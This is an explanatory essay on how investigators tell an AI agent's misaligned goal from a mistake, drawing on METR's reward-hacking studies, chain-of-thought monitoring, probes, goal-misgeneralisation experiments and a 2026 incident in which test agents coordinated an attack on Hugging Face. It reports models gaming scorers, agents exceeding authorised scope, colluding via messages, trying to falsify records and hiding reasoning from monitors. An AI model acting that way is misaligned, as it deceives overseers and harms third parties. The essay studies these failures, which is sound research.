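When people say that an agent knew something, they may mean any of three things:

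- **The information was available.** It was somewhere in the model's weights or in the text in front of it. The log establishes this much about the login dates.
- **The agent used the information in this run.** The dates affected what it did or wrote. An agent that read the whole table but picked accounts by looking for "test" in the email address had the dates and made no use of them.
- **The agent was aware that the operator would object.** An agent might notice that 300 accounts belong to active customers and still believe that the company wants them gone, perhaps because it thinks the company is closing that service.

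Availability comes close to satisfying Shah and colleagues' definition, while misalignment in Christiano's sense is hard to establish without awareness.

Even when a model had the relevant information, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the model used it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a programming task whose instructions limited models to a small set of operations. The models often used forbidden operations, and this often earned them a very high score because the scoring program was bad at detecting violations. METR couldn't tell whether the models had learned to break the rule for the sake of the score or had forgotten it.

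The company can test whether the agent uses the login dates by rerunning the job on copies of the database with different dates. If the agent deletes different accounts, the dates influence its choice. If it deletes the same accounts, it may have ignored the dates, or it may have understood them and gone ahead regardless. To tell which, the company has to check whether the dates affect anything else the agent does. For example, if the agent's report normally includes a table of deleted accounts by last login, and the agent drops the table only when many of the logins are recent, it is using the dates to decide what to leave out.

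### What the agent wrote as it worked

The chain of thought is often the best evidence because the model produces it during the run, not in reply to an investigator. If the clean-up agent wrote "these 300 look like real customers, but the job is to get the count down", it used the information and came close to stating that the company would object.

METR tested whether such reasoning reveals reward hacking, scoring well on the measure of a task without doing the task as intended. It instructed a model to estimate how likely a piece of reasoning and the answer that followed were to involve reward hacking. OpenAI ran this classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries to its model o3 and gave METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random ones. METR's staff read the flagged reasoning and confirmed that the classifier had identified it correctly. o3 therefore sometimes wrote about its cheating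 plainly enough for a reader to recognise it, but the test didn't measure how often o3 cheated without writing about it.

Silence is therefore harder to interpret than an admission. Suppose an agent that notices the customers mentions them in its reasoning 80% of the time. An agent that doesn't notice them never mentions them, so it is five times as likely to be silent. If the first agent mentions the customers only 40% of the time, the factor falls to about 1.7, and silence gives the company very little evidence either way.

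Investigators use "monitorability" to mean how much a reader can learn about a model's conduct from its reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. If such a model's reasoning never mentions customers, that is weaker evidence of ignorance than it would be for a model that wrote more openly.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less revealing. METR warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it reward hacking, the model may learn to hack in ways the monitor misses. In the worst case, it would leave all its misaligned reasoning out of its chain of thought. If a model has been trained this way, a chain of thought with no sign of misalignment is poor evidence that the model behaved well.

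A model's written reasoning can also mislead. METR found that o3's reasoning was terse and often not in complete sentences, so readers have to infer much of the meaning. The reason a model writes down may not be the one that produced the action. An agent might write "inactive, safe to delete" next to every account out of habit, without comparing any dates.

### Asking the model afterwards

The company could ask the agent whether it knew. METR did something similar with o3 after asking it to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model's plan was to return the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, and to stop the scorer from measuring the program's speed properly. METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. But on some other tasks, it reliably said that its reward hacking was in line with what users wanted.

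The 10 answers show that o3 judged this one plan consistently, but they don't measure how often it recognises cheating in general. More importantly, the question itself may have prompted the judgement. To check for this, an investigator can show the same plan to a fresh copy of the model and say that someone else wrote it. If the fresh copy also answers "no", the original answer shows that the model can recognise the problem, but not that it did so before acting.

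METR's experiments with the prompt are stronger evidence because o3 had the information before it made its plan. On another task, METR tested four additions to the prompt, running each 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to reward hack in most runs. It also planned to reward hack in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

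METR concedes that o3 probably found that last scenario contrived and might act differently if it believed the stakes were real. METR also considers whether models see such tests as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. An explicit instruction not to cheat makes this explanation less likely, though a model could still believe its trick didn't count as cheating.

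An admission is generally better evidence than a denial, because a model may deny having known either to hide something or because it honestly never noticed. Models often admit to incomplete work when asked, according to Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research. But some models agree too readily with whoever is questioning them, so "Which of these accounts belonged to customers, and when did you find out?" is a better question than "You knew these were customers, didn't you?" The company can then compare the answer with the log.

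In 2025 OpenAI published work on training models to volunteer this information. After its main answer, the model writes a "confession", a report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. During training, the confession is graded only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't lower the grade for the main answer, which removes one reason to lie. But a model can confess only what it recognises as a fault, so an agent that never noticed the customers would honestly report a successful clean-up. The grader also has to judge whether a confession is honest, and if it regularly misses some kind of fault, training may teach the model that it can safely leave that fault out.

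### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe avoids relying on the model's own account. As the model processes each account, the units in its network take on values that researchers can record as a list of numbers, h. They label some accounts as customers and others as test accounts, then fit a weight for each number. For a new account, a simple probe estimates

P(customer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

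where w·h is the weighted sum of the numbers and b is a constant. If the probe correctly sorts accounts that it has not seen before, the model's activity contains information that separates customers from test accounts.

That shows the information was available inside the model, which the log can't show, but it may have played no part in the model's decision. The probe may also have found something only correlated with being a customer. If every customer in the sample has a recent date and every test account has an old one, the probe may be detecting the date, even if the model never inferred from it that the account belonged to a customer.

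To test whether the model uses the signal, researchers can change the signal inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes. This test has the same weakness as changing the dates in the database, because an agent that understood the signal and disregarded it may delete the same accounts either way. The agent's reasoning and report are again worth comparing across the two versions.

Testing whether the system knew the company would object takes a different probe, trained on different examples. If the company in every example wants to keep its customers, "this is a customer" and "the company would object" always occur together, and the probe can't separate them. The examples should include firms that are closing down and want every account deleted. Even then, a probe trained on simple examples may fail in the middle of a long job. A company that rents its agent from a developer usually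 can't run probes, because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests in July 2026 left extensive records of their reasoning. Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported that they might not have considered their work cheating. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the incident said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. The agents' reasoning has since made this interpretation much harder to defend, though it was a reasonable one given their actions.

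Two METR staff members and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, all of which included the agents' raw chains of thought. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things.

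In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. The instructions said that it could use only that weakness and would fail if it got in any other way. But ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into in the specified way, so many agents had impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack.

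Within hours, agents had found an unintended way to work out the flags. Having read the paper that describes ExploitGym, they believed that a scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. As METR understands it, the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flags they had worked out.

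Instead, they looked for ways to make the cheating seem legitimate, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. It found 89 that were looking for solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 that wanted to help the other agents. (An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.)

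The agents often reasoned explicitly about the limits of the task. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Others asked themselves whether taking part was ethical or within scope. The investigators found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

The agents also appear to have used this knowledge. Some warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, because they expected the scorer to disqualify anyone who had seen it too early. One agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent complied. One agent recognised another's activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it.

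### Misalignment or a misjudgement of scope

The case for misalignment is that the agents had clear instructions, discussed them at length and worked hard to get round them. They also tried to disguise how they had obtained a flag, which makes little sense unless they expected someone, or at least an automatic check, to object. The agent that stayed out shows that at least one could recognise the problem and act on it. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article on the technical report, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

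One argument for a misjudgement of scope is that OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something and had unintentionally given many of them tasks they couldn't do as instructed. OpenAI calls their actions a byproduct of trying to solve the tests. Its technical report also describes earlier episodes that look more innocent. In May, for example, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on a shared service asking whichever agent found the file to upload it. Agents could leave such notes using the access OpenAI had given them. Copies of the research model trained during this period may have come to treat messages from other agents as a normal part of the work.

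By July, those messages included requests and assignments. METR says the agents may have taken these as instructions. One researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with others in certain cases. Of the 100 agents in METR's sample, 25 had joined at least partly because of an assignment or division of labour. Some agents that noticed a problem took it to the group, as if the group had the authority to settle it.

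This plausibly explains why agents used the message board and accepted work from one another, but it explains the attack much less convincingly. An agent that sincerely misjudges its scope believes the operator would allow what it is doing, and several agents wrote that the operator would not. The impossible tasks explain why the agents were looking for another way to succeed, but the instructions had ruled those other ways out. Joining the attack after recognising it as out of scope is better classified as misalignment under the intent definition.

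The finding that agents knew they were out of scope rests on a check of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it is uncertain how many of the 700 agents knew. Even if those transcripts were a fair random sample and none showed an agent that thought the attack was allowed, about 10% of all the agents could still have thought so if 30 transcripts were checked, or about 26% if 10 were. An agent that wrote nothing about scope may also not have thought about it.

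GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the analysis. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. That bias would probably make the agents look better than they were, but the analysis also contained ordinary errors that could make them look better or worse. OpenAI limited how much raw reasoning the investigators could publish, so many published passages are paraphrases, some marked as uncertain.

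The written reasoning may be more trustworthy than usual here. Many agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions, but a search of all the transcripts found no evidence that any planned to falsify their reasoning to fool the scorer. METR thinks this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which would give models less reason to worry about who reads their reasoning.

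Agents rarely wrote about hiding from people, as opposed to automatic checks, but that doesn't show that they thought people would approve. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. One thought that reporting exposed passwords was not its task, and others saw no way to report anything. An agent that saw no way to report the attack was not concealing it from OpenAI in the same way as one that could have reported it and chose not to.

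The investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it, so they couldn't rerun the test with a clear statement that messages from other agents carry no authority. If most copies had then stayed away from Hugging Face, deference to other agents would have explained much of the attack. If they had joined anyway, the remaining possible causes would have included a strong drive to finish the task and a wish to help the group. Those two causes require different changes in training.

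## Telling a lost skill from a wrong goal

Besides reading a system's logs and questioning it, an investigator who can still run the system can put it in a situation that differs from its training and watch how it fails. It may lose the skill it showed in training, which is capability misgeneralisation, or it may keep acting skilfully towards something other than the intended goal, which is goal misgeneralisation.

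Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the developer rewards exactly the right thing. Several goals may lead to the same behaviour throughout training, so the rewards can't favour the intended one. The difference appears only when the system is in a situation where those goals lead to different actions.

### The CoinRun experiment

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believed was the first experimental demonstration. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, and rewarded it only for getting the coin. Then they moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end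 of the level.

The same game can also produce a capability failure. In their slides for a later version of the paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues give an example in which changing the images' contrast corrupts what the agent sees.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. This sounds like partial success, but a crude program that did nothing except move and jump to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and getting stuck less often. It missed the coin in about 41% of levels, which includes levels where it died or got stuck as well as those where it ran past. (The original experiment used a different baseline, and its scores were quite different.)

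In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind found a neater way to check whether the agent was looking for the coin. They made the coin invisible, and the agent earned almost the same reward as before. It had evidently been running into coins by accident.

Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed at random 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. Even 2% cut how often the agent ran past the coin to roughly a third. However, the agents trained with more variety also died or got stuck more often. They may have learned that running right was not enough before they became good at anything more complicated. Measuring only how often the agents got the coin would have hidden that one kind of failure was partly replacing the other.

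### Measuring whether behaviour is goal-directed

Saying that a system "ran skilfully to the wrong place" is a judgement, and Koch and colleagues tried to turn it into a calculation in the later version of their paper. They compared two explanations of a system's path through a grid of squares. Either the system is an agent heading for some square, or it is a device following a fixed rule such as "turn left at a wall".

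To calculate how well the first explanation fits a path τ, they took every reachable square as a possible goal. For each one, they worked out how probable the path would be for an agent that headed there but sometimes moved at random. Averaging over all the goals gives p_agt(τ). They did the same over all the possible fixed rules to get p_dev(τ). If the two explanations start out equally likely, the probability that the path came from an agent is

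P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

They applied this to four kinds of path:

| Path | Probability that it came from an agent |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised route | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |

The second path earns little reward but clearly heads toward a goal, so Koch and colleagues class it as goal misgeneralisation. The third is a capability failure. The calculation separates the paths well, but these were easy cases because the researchers had generated each path to fit its description. They acknowledge that in larger environments it is hard to say in advance how likely each goal is, and that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Nobody could list every goal that an agent with access to a company's database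 might have.

### A definition that requires ability

On the definition that Koch and colleagues used, a system shows goal misgeneralisation if it acts in a goal-directed way in the new situation but earns little reward. Shah and colleagues add that it must have been able to do what was intended. On their definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when three things are true in the new situation:

- The system is capable of pursuing the intended goal. Following the Codex paper, they count it as capable if someone could quickly get it to do so by prompting or a little fine-tuning, compared with training it from scratch.
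- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal, meaning that it performs that other task well without any further tuning.

The first condition excludes systems that could not have done better, and the third excludes systems that behave randomly.

One example shows both capability and goal misgeneralisation in the same agent. The agent moved around a simulated landscape and had to visit coloured spheres in an order it wasn't told. During training, a partner program often visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a capability failure. When they instead replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent still navigated the obstacles capably, but its goal was wrong. It kept following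 the partner even though it could observe that it was losing points, and it scored far worse than random movement would have.

This agent clearly meets the definition's second and third conditions, because it failed to visit the spheres in order and was very good at following its partner. It is less clear whether the agent was capable of the intended behaviour, which was to notice the lost points and work out the order alone. Shah and colleagues list moving around and imitating others as the agent's abilities, but neither establishes that it could have worked out the order. They say only that it would have been straightforward in principle for the agent to realise that it was going wrong.

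In another of their examples, they gave the language model Gopher ten sample conversations in which a user asks for the value of an expression such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for both before answering. Gopher coped well with new expressions that had one or three unknowns. But when the user asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and correctly answered 8 only after the user told it that 6 was 6.

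All three conditions hold here. Gopher could do the sum, since it gave the right answer one step later. It was prompted to give the value when it knew all the variables, but it did not. Its behaviour fits another goal, to ask at least one question before answering. In every sample, that goal had led to the same behaviour as the intended one, to ask only when necessary.

Shah and colleagues say their definition doesn't require a system to represent a goal internally or have a "desire" to pursue it, so their finding about Gopher doesn't settle whether the model was misaligned in Christiano's sense. Gopher may have inferred from the samples that the user wanted a question first, which would be a mistake about the user's wishes, or it may not have represented the user at all.

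### The test by diverging situations

These experiments suggest a procedure that an investigator can follow without the mathematics:

1. List the goals, including the intended one, that would have produced the same good behaviour in training.
2. Build a situation in which those goals call for different actions, and write down what each would lead the system to do.
3. Include some cases in which all the goals call for the same action, to check that the skill has survived.
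4. Run the system and compare what it does with the predictions.

Suppose the developer trained the clean-up agent on practice databases that contained only two kinds of account, old test accounts without a phone number and new customers with one. Three goals would have fitted this training equally well: to delete old test accounts, to delete all old accounts, or to delete every account without a phone number. The company could make a test database with 50 accounts of each of these four kinds:

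| Accounts | Goal: old test accounts (intended) | Goal: all old accounts | Goal: accounts without a phone number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test accounts, no phone number | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| Old test accounts, phone number | Delete | Delete | Keep |
| Old customers, phone number | Keep | Delete | Keep |
| New customers, no phone number | Keep | Keep | Delete |

If the agent deletes 48, 47, 46 and 1 accounts from the four groups, its behaviour has been redirected towards deleting everything old. If it deletes about half of each group, it has probably lost the skill, although it might be following a goal that isn't on the list. The first row is the control, because none of the three goals would explain an agent doing badly there.

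A low score alone doesn't establish goal misgeneralisation, so *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also measures how well its agents do on levels where the intended goal and the wrong goal agree, and how well they achieve the wrong goal on levels where the two diverge. In one game, agents had to collect keys to open chests, and the levels where the goals diverged had at most three chests within reach. An agent carrying more than three keys in those levels was therefore probably putting too much weight on collecting keys.

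Listing the goals the agent might have learned is the hardest step. A company that rents its agent rarely knows what was in the training data and may have to guess at them from what the deleted customers have in common. Armstrong and colleagues automated this step for CoinRun. Their software compared images from training with images from the new levels and produced two candidate goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. After a person chose between them, the retrained agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Without that choice, an agent that pursued the average of the two goals got it in 65.42%. The researchers were promoting their company's own method, and telling two goals apart in a video game is much easier than finding every goal that would fit an office job.

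The list should also include the possibility that training rewarded the wrong thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a developer can specify a goal badly and the system can then misgeneralise it. Shah and colleagues ran into this difficulty with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. They suspected that it had learned to be informative on harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the people who graded its answers to put helpfulness first, so some may have rewarded harmful answers. If so, the model generalised correctly from faulty training.

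### Partial skill and half-learned goals

The procedure works best when a system's skill either survives completely or disappears. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of current AI systems as "jagged", because they do well on some difficult tasks and fail at some simpler ones, such as counting objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work.

A gap in skill can look like a goal. Suppose the agent misreads dates written in the European order, so that a customer who last logged in on 3 December appears to have been away since March. It will reliably delete many of the customers whose records use that format, as if it were targeting them. The company should then ask the agent what a few such dates mean. If it gets them wrong, a gap in skill explains the pattern.

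A wrong goal can also look like a lost skill. Koch and colleagues counted an agent that died or got stuck as a capability failure. But Armstrong and colleagues describe a level in which the ordinary agent got stuck on the left, apparently because monsters blocked its way to the right. Their retrained agent jumped straight to a coin near the monsters, since getting the coin ends the level before the monsters can do any harm. The ordinary agent may have been able to reach the coin too, and got stuck only because it was trying to get past the monsters.

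Training can also leave a system somewhere between two goals. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a simple game to collect apples and avoid monsters. The agents could also pick up shields, which destroy monsters but earn nothing themselves. One agent trained only on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. But it did not ignore the apples, and its behaviour fell between that of an agent that always prefers shields and one that collects them only for protection. Agents trained on 100-step games did not have this problem.

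Shah and colleagues describe the first agent's goal as "collect apples and shields". But anyone who is free to combine goals after seeing the result can describe almost any behaviour as the pursuit of some mixture. Investigators can prevent this by writing down the predictions beforehand. If none of them fits, they can propose a mixture and test it on new cases.

Further testing may show that a goal that seemed clear fits only one part of an agent. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. Koch and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, although the critic rated the position just before the wall most highly. Until then, "reach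 the end of the level" had described both parts well, but the actor had learned to keep moving right.

### A wrong belief about the coin

A person who wants the coin would also run past it if she were convinced that coins are always at the right-hand end and took the one in the middle for decoration. She has the intended goal and her skill is intact, but she has a false belief about where the coin is. Under the intent definition, she has made a mistake.

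A system's behavior after its belief turns out to be false can help to tell a lost skill from a wrong goal. Armstrong and colleagues show the ordinary agent jumping against the right-hand wall forever while the coin is visible behind the agent. A person who wanted the coin would surely have turned round. But the agent that Koch and colleagues trained had no memory of earlier frames, so it couldn't have detected that it had been at the wall for some time. For a system that simple, there may be no real difference between wanting to reach the end and believing that the coin is there.

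False beliefs can cause both capability misgeneralisation and goal misgeneralisation. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that choose their own targets and may be wrong about which ones they can reach. It argues that correcting these errors reduces both kinds of misgeneralisation, because judging whether a target is reachable is a skill and also influences which targets the agent chooses.

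This makes it risky to treat every redirected system as misaligned. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists goal misgeneralisation among the causes of misalignment and treats accidents separately. That classification makes sense for a system that has acquired another goal. But testing a system in situations where the intended goal and the other goal call for different actions would give the same result if the system had the right goal and a false belief. A mathematical proof shows how generally different combinations of goals and errors can explain the same behaviour.

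The investigator can at least try correcting a language-model agent's belief. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that has always booked restaurant tables when Alice wanted to see her friends. Then a pandemic begins, and Alice prefers video calls. If the assistant books a table because it doesn't know about the change, it has made a mistake. But in their story it already knows that she would prefer a call, so ignorance of her preference can't explain why it tries to talk her into the restaurant, at one point lying about the risk of infection.

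Suppose a clean-up agent told to delete "old test accounts" deletes every old account. Rewording the instruction can show whether the agent had read the phrase as "old accounts, such as test accounts". If it restates the instruction correctly and still deletes old customer accounts, a misunderstanding is no longer a good explanation.

### Evidence from language models

Researchers designed many of the clearest examples to show goal misgeneralisation, and Shah and colleagues concede that these examples reveal little about how common it is. More recent work on language models shows that it also occurs outside small games, but this work also reveals little about its frequency.

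*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a close equivalent of CoinRun. The researchers trained models on multiple-choice questions where the right answer was always A. The models earned the same reward whether they chose A because it was right or because it came first, and they learned to go by position. Their behaviour also changed on kinds of data they had not trained on.

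On a four-option test with the correct answers placed at random, a model that always picks A will score about 25%, the same as one that has lost all its knowledge and guesses. An investigator can't tell them apart by accuracy alone, but can by looking at which options they chose, because the guesses will be spread evenly. The investigator can also ask the same questions without any options. If the model answers them correctly, it has kept its knowledge, and something else led it to choose A, which could still be a belief that the answer key always lists A.

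A model's reasoning may help to tell a lost skill from a wrong goal, but not always. The same paper cites a 2023 experiment in which the answer to every sample question in the prompt was A. The models then argued for A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. It also cites Young (2026), who gave reasoning models misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, its reasoning acknowledged the hint but its answer did not, so an investigator who read only the answers would have missed the cause.

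Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in many other areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that these examples have included harmful advice, reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art. It groups emergent misalignment with goal misgeneralisation as a form of unintended generalisation. But "behaves badly in many areas" is a much vaguer goal than "reaches the end of the level", so fewer test results could contradict the claim that a model has it.

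The paper also cites a finding from 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. If such a model starts to help with dangerous requests, it may have become worse at recognising them, or it may recognise them and no longer refuse. The investigator can test this by asking it to sort requests into dangerous and harmless ones. If it sorts them correctly but still helps with the dangerous ones, it probably hasn't lost the ability to recognise them.

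Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model may be able to tell a test from real use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now do this more often. A database with exactly 50 accounts in each of four groups looks artificial, and an agent that treats the job as a test may be more careful than usual. The company would do better to start from a copy of its real records, change as few of them as possible, and include the job among the agent's ordinary work.

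## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a wrong goal from a mistake

Even if the company knew what its agent would do in every possible situation, it couldn't determine from that alone whether the agent wanted the customers gone or deleted them by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They wrote about an AI that watches a person to find out what the person wants, which is also the setting of Kosoy's objection to the intent definition. The mathematics is the same when a person watches an AI.

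### Rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as two parts. The reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1, and represents what the agent wants. The planner, p, turns those scores into conduct. It covers the agent's skill, but also its biases and false beliefs. Together they produce the policy, π, a complete list of what the agent does in each situation:

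p(R) = π

In these terms, a mistake is the right reward function with a faulty planner, and a wrong goal is a wrong reward function. An observer sees only the policy π and must infer both the planner p and the reward function R from it. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them, because a planner can simply return π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

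In the example of the deleted accounts, the agent can delete or keep each account, and it meets both test accounts and customer accounts. It deletes both kinds. If keeping an account always scores 0, each row of the table explains everything the agent did.

| Explanation | Score for deleting a test account | Score for deleting a customer | How the planner chooses | What a faultless planner would do |
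|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong aim, no error | +1 | +1 | Picks the higher score | Delete both |
| 2. Right aim, ordinary error | +1 | −1 | Takes every account for a test account, then picks the higher score | Delete only test accounts |
| 3. Wants to keep everything, always chooses badly | −1 | −1 | Picks the lower score | Keep both |
| 4. Wants only customers gone, errs twice | −1 | +1 | Takes every account for a test account, then picks the lower score | Delete only customers |
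| 5. No aim | 0 | 0 | Ignores the scores and deletes | Either |

Row 1 is misalignment because deleting a customer scores 1 and keeping one scores 0, so a good planner deletes the customer. Row 2 is a mistake because deleting a customer scores −1, but the planner looks up the score for a test account, finds +1, and also deletes the customer.

More tests would rule out some explanations, but others would still fit. If the company points out which accounts have recent payments and the agent then leaves them alone, row 1 no longer fits as it stands. But an agent that scores +1 for deleting any account nobody has warned it about would behave the same way in both the old record and the new one. The proof already allows for every test the company could run, because it starts from the complete policy.

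### Why the simplest explanation may be false

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Row 4 looks like a contrived explanation that this rule should exclude. To test whether it does, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, a very general measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x.

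Take the explanation with no aim. A program that contains any fitting pair can produce the policy by running the planner on the reward function, which adds a short instruction of length a. A program that contains the policy can produce the no-aim pair by adding a reward of zero and a planner that always returns the policy, which takes another short instruction, of length b. Therefore

K(no-aim pair) ≤ K(any fitting pair) + a + b

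No explanation, however sensible, can be simpler than the no-aim explanation by more than a + b. The same argument applies to the explanation that the agent's only goal is to do exactly what it does, scoring 1 for each action it takes and 0 for any other.

Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't separate the reversed pairs either. Row 4 is row 2 with the sign of every score changed and "higher" replaced by "lower". A program that picks the lowest score is about as short as one that picks the highest, so the two rows are about equally simple, even though one describes a well-meaning agent and the other an agent that wants to destroy customers' accounts.

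Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would find sensible is considerably more complex than the simplest ones, because human error is intricate. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann call this claim a conjecture, and it is weaker than the rest of their argument. Intricate behaviour needs a long program anyway, and the sensible explanation might be the shortest way to produce it. Even so, simplicity would not decide between rows 2 and 4.

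The result depends on several assumptions. The observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, which makes the conclusion stronger, since a real investigator knows less. The policy is deterministic. The programming language is "reasonable", meaning that it can express steps such as "run the planner on the reward function" briefly. This requirement rules out languages designed to make a favoured explanation one symbol long. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Any rule that turns scores into actions counts as a planner, however strange. Most attempts to preserve the distinction reject this last assumption.

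### Assumptions about normal error

People judge one another's motives every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) suggests that these include assumptions about mistakes. Participants followed an agent's movements and picked the gem they thought it was after, including when it made a mistake it couldn't undo. A model that allowed for mistakes in planning and acting matched their answers better than the usual model of noisy rationality.

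Assumptions like these rule out rows 3 and 4. A planner that reliably picks the worst action needs as much skill as one that reliably picks the best, and people don't plan that way. Choosing between rows 1 and 2 is harder, because it depends on whether mistaking 300 customers for test accounts is a normal error for this agent. Experience with people is a poor guide to that, because an AI system with otherwise excellent skills could easily be unable to read European dates, which would be very unusual in a human bookkeeper.

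Measuring what a system can do is better than guessing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They score it as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings. Suppose its towers would average 15 centimetres if it chose blocks at random and 18 if it made full use of its measuring skill, but they actually average 16.5. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its skill allows.

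The researchers found the expected result by giving each model the measuring job separately. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job, and most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling one model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the method still applies.

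A low goal-directedness score suggests that lack of skill doesn't fully explain a bad result, but it doesn't show what else does. Everitt and colleagues tested only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may also have trained models to finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring carefully during a task. They also have to assume that a small job takes less motivation than a large one. If a model held back on the small job too, they would underestimate its skill and overestimate its goal-directedness.

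When the company's agent misreads dates in a test and the company concludes that it can't read them, the company makes the same assumption, that the agent was trying. This is reasonable for most agents in a simple test, and much easier to defend than a guess about what the agent wanted when the original failure happened. The assumption therefore lets us tell a wrong goal from a mistake in ordinary cases, but it doesn't help with a system that may have reason to hide what it can do.

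### What the developer knows about training

A developer has evidence beyond the agent's behaviour because it chose the training tasks and how they were graded. If the training data contained few European dates, it is more plausible that the agent misread them. A wrong goal becomes more plausible if the grader rewarded a low account count without checking whether the removed accounts belonged to customers.

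Grades reward or penalise behaviour, and all five explanations in the table fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun experiment showed that even a correct reward is weak evidence about what an agent learned to pursue.

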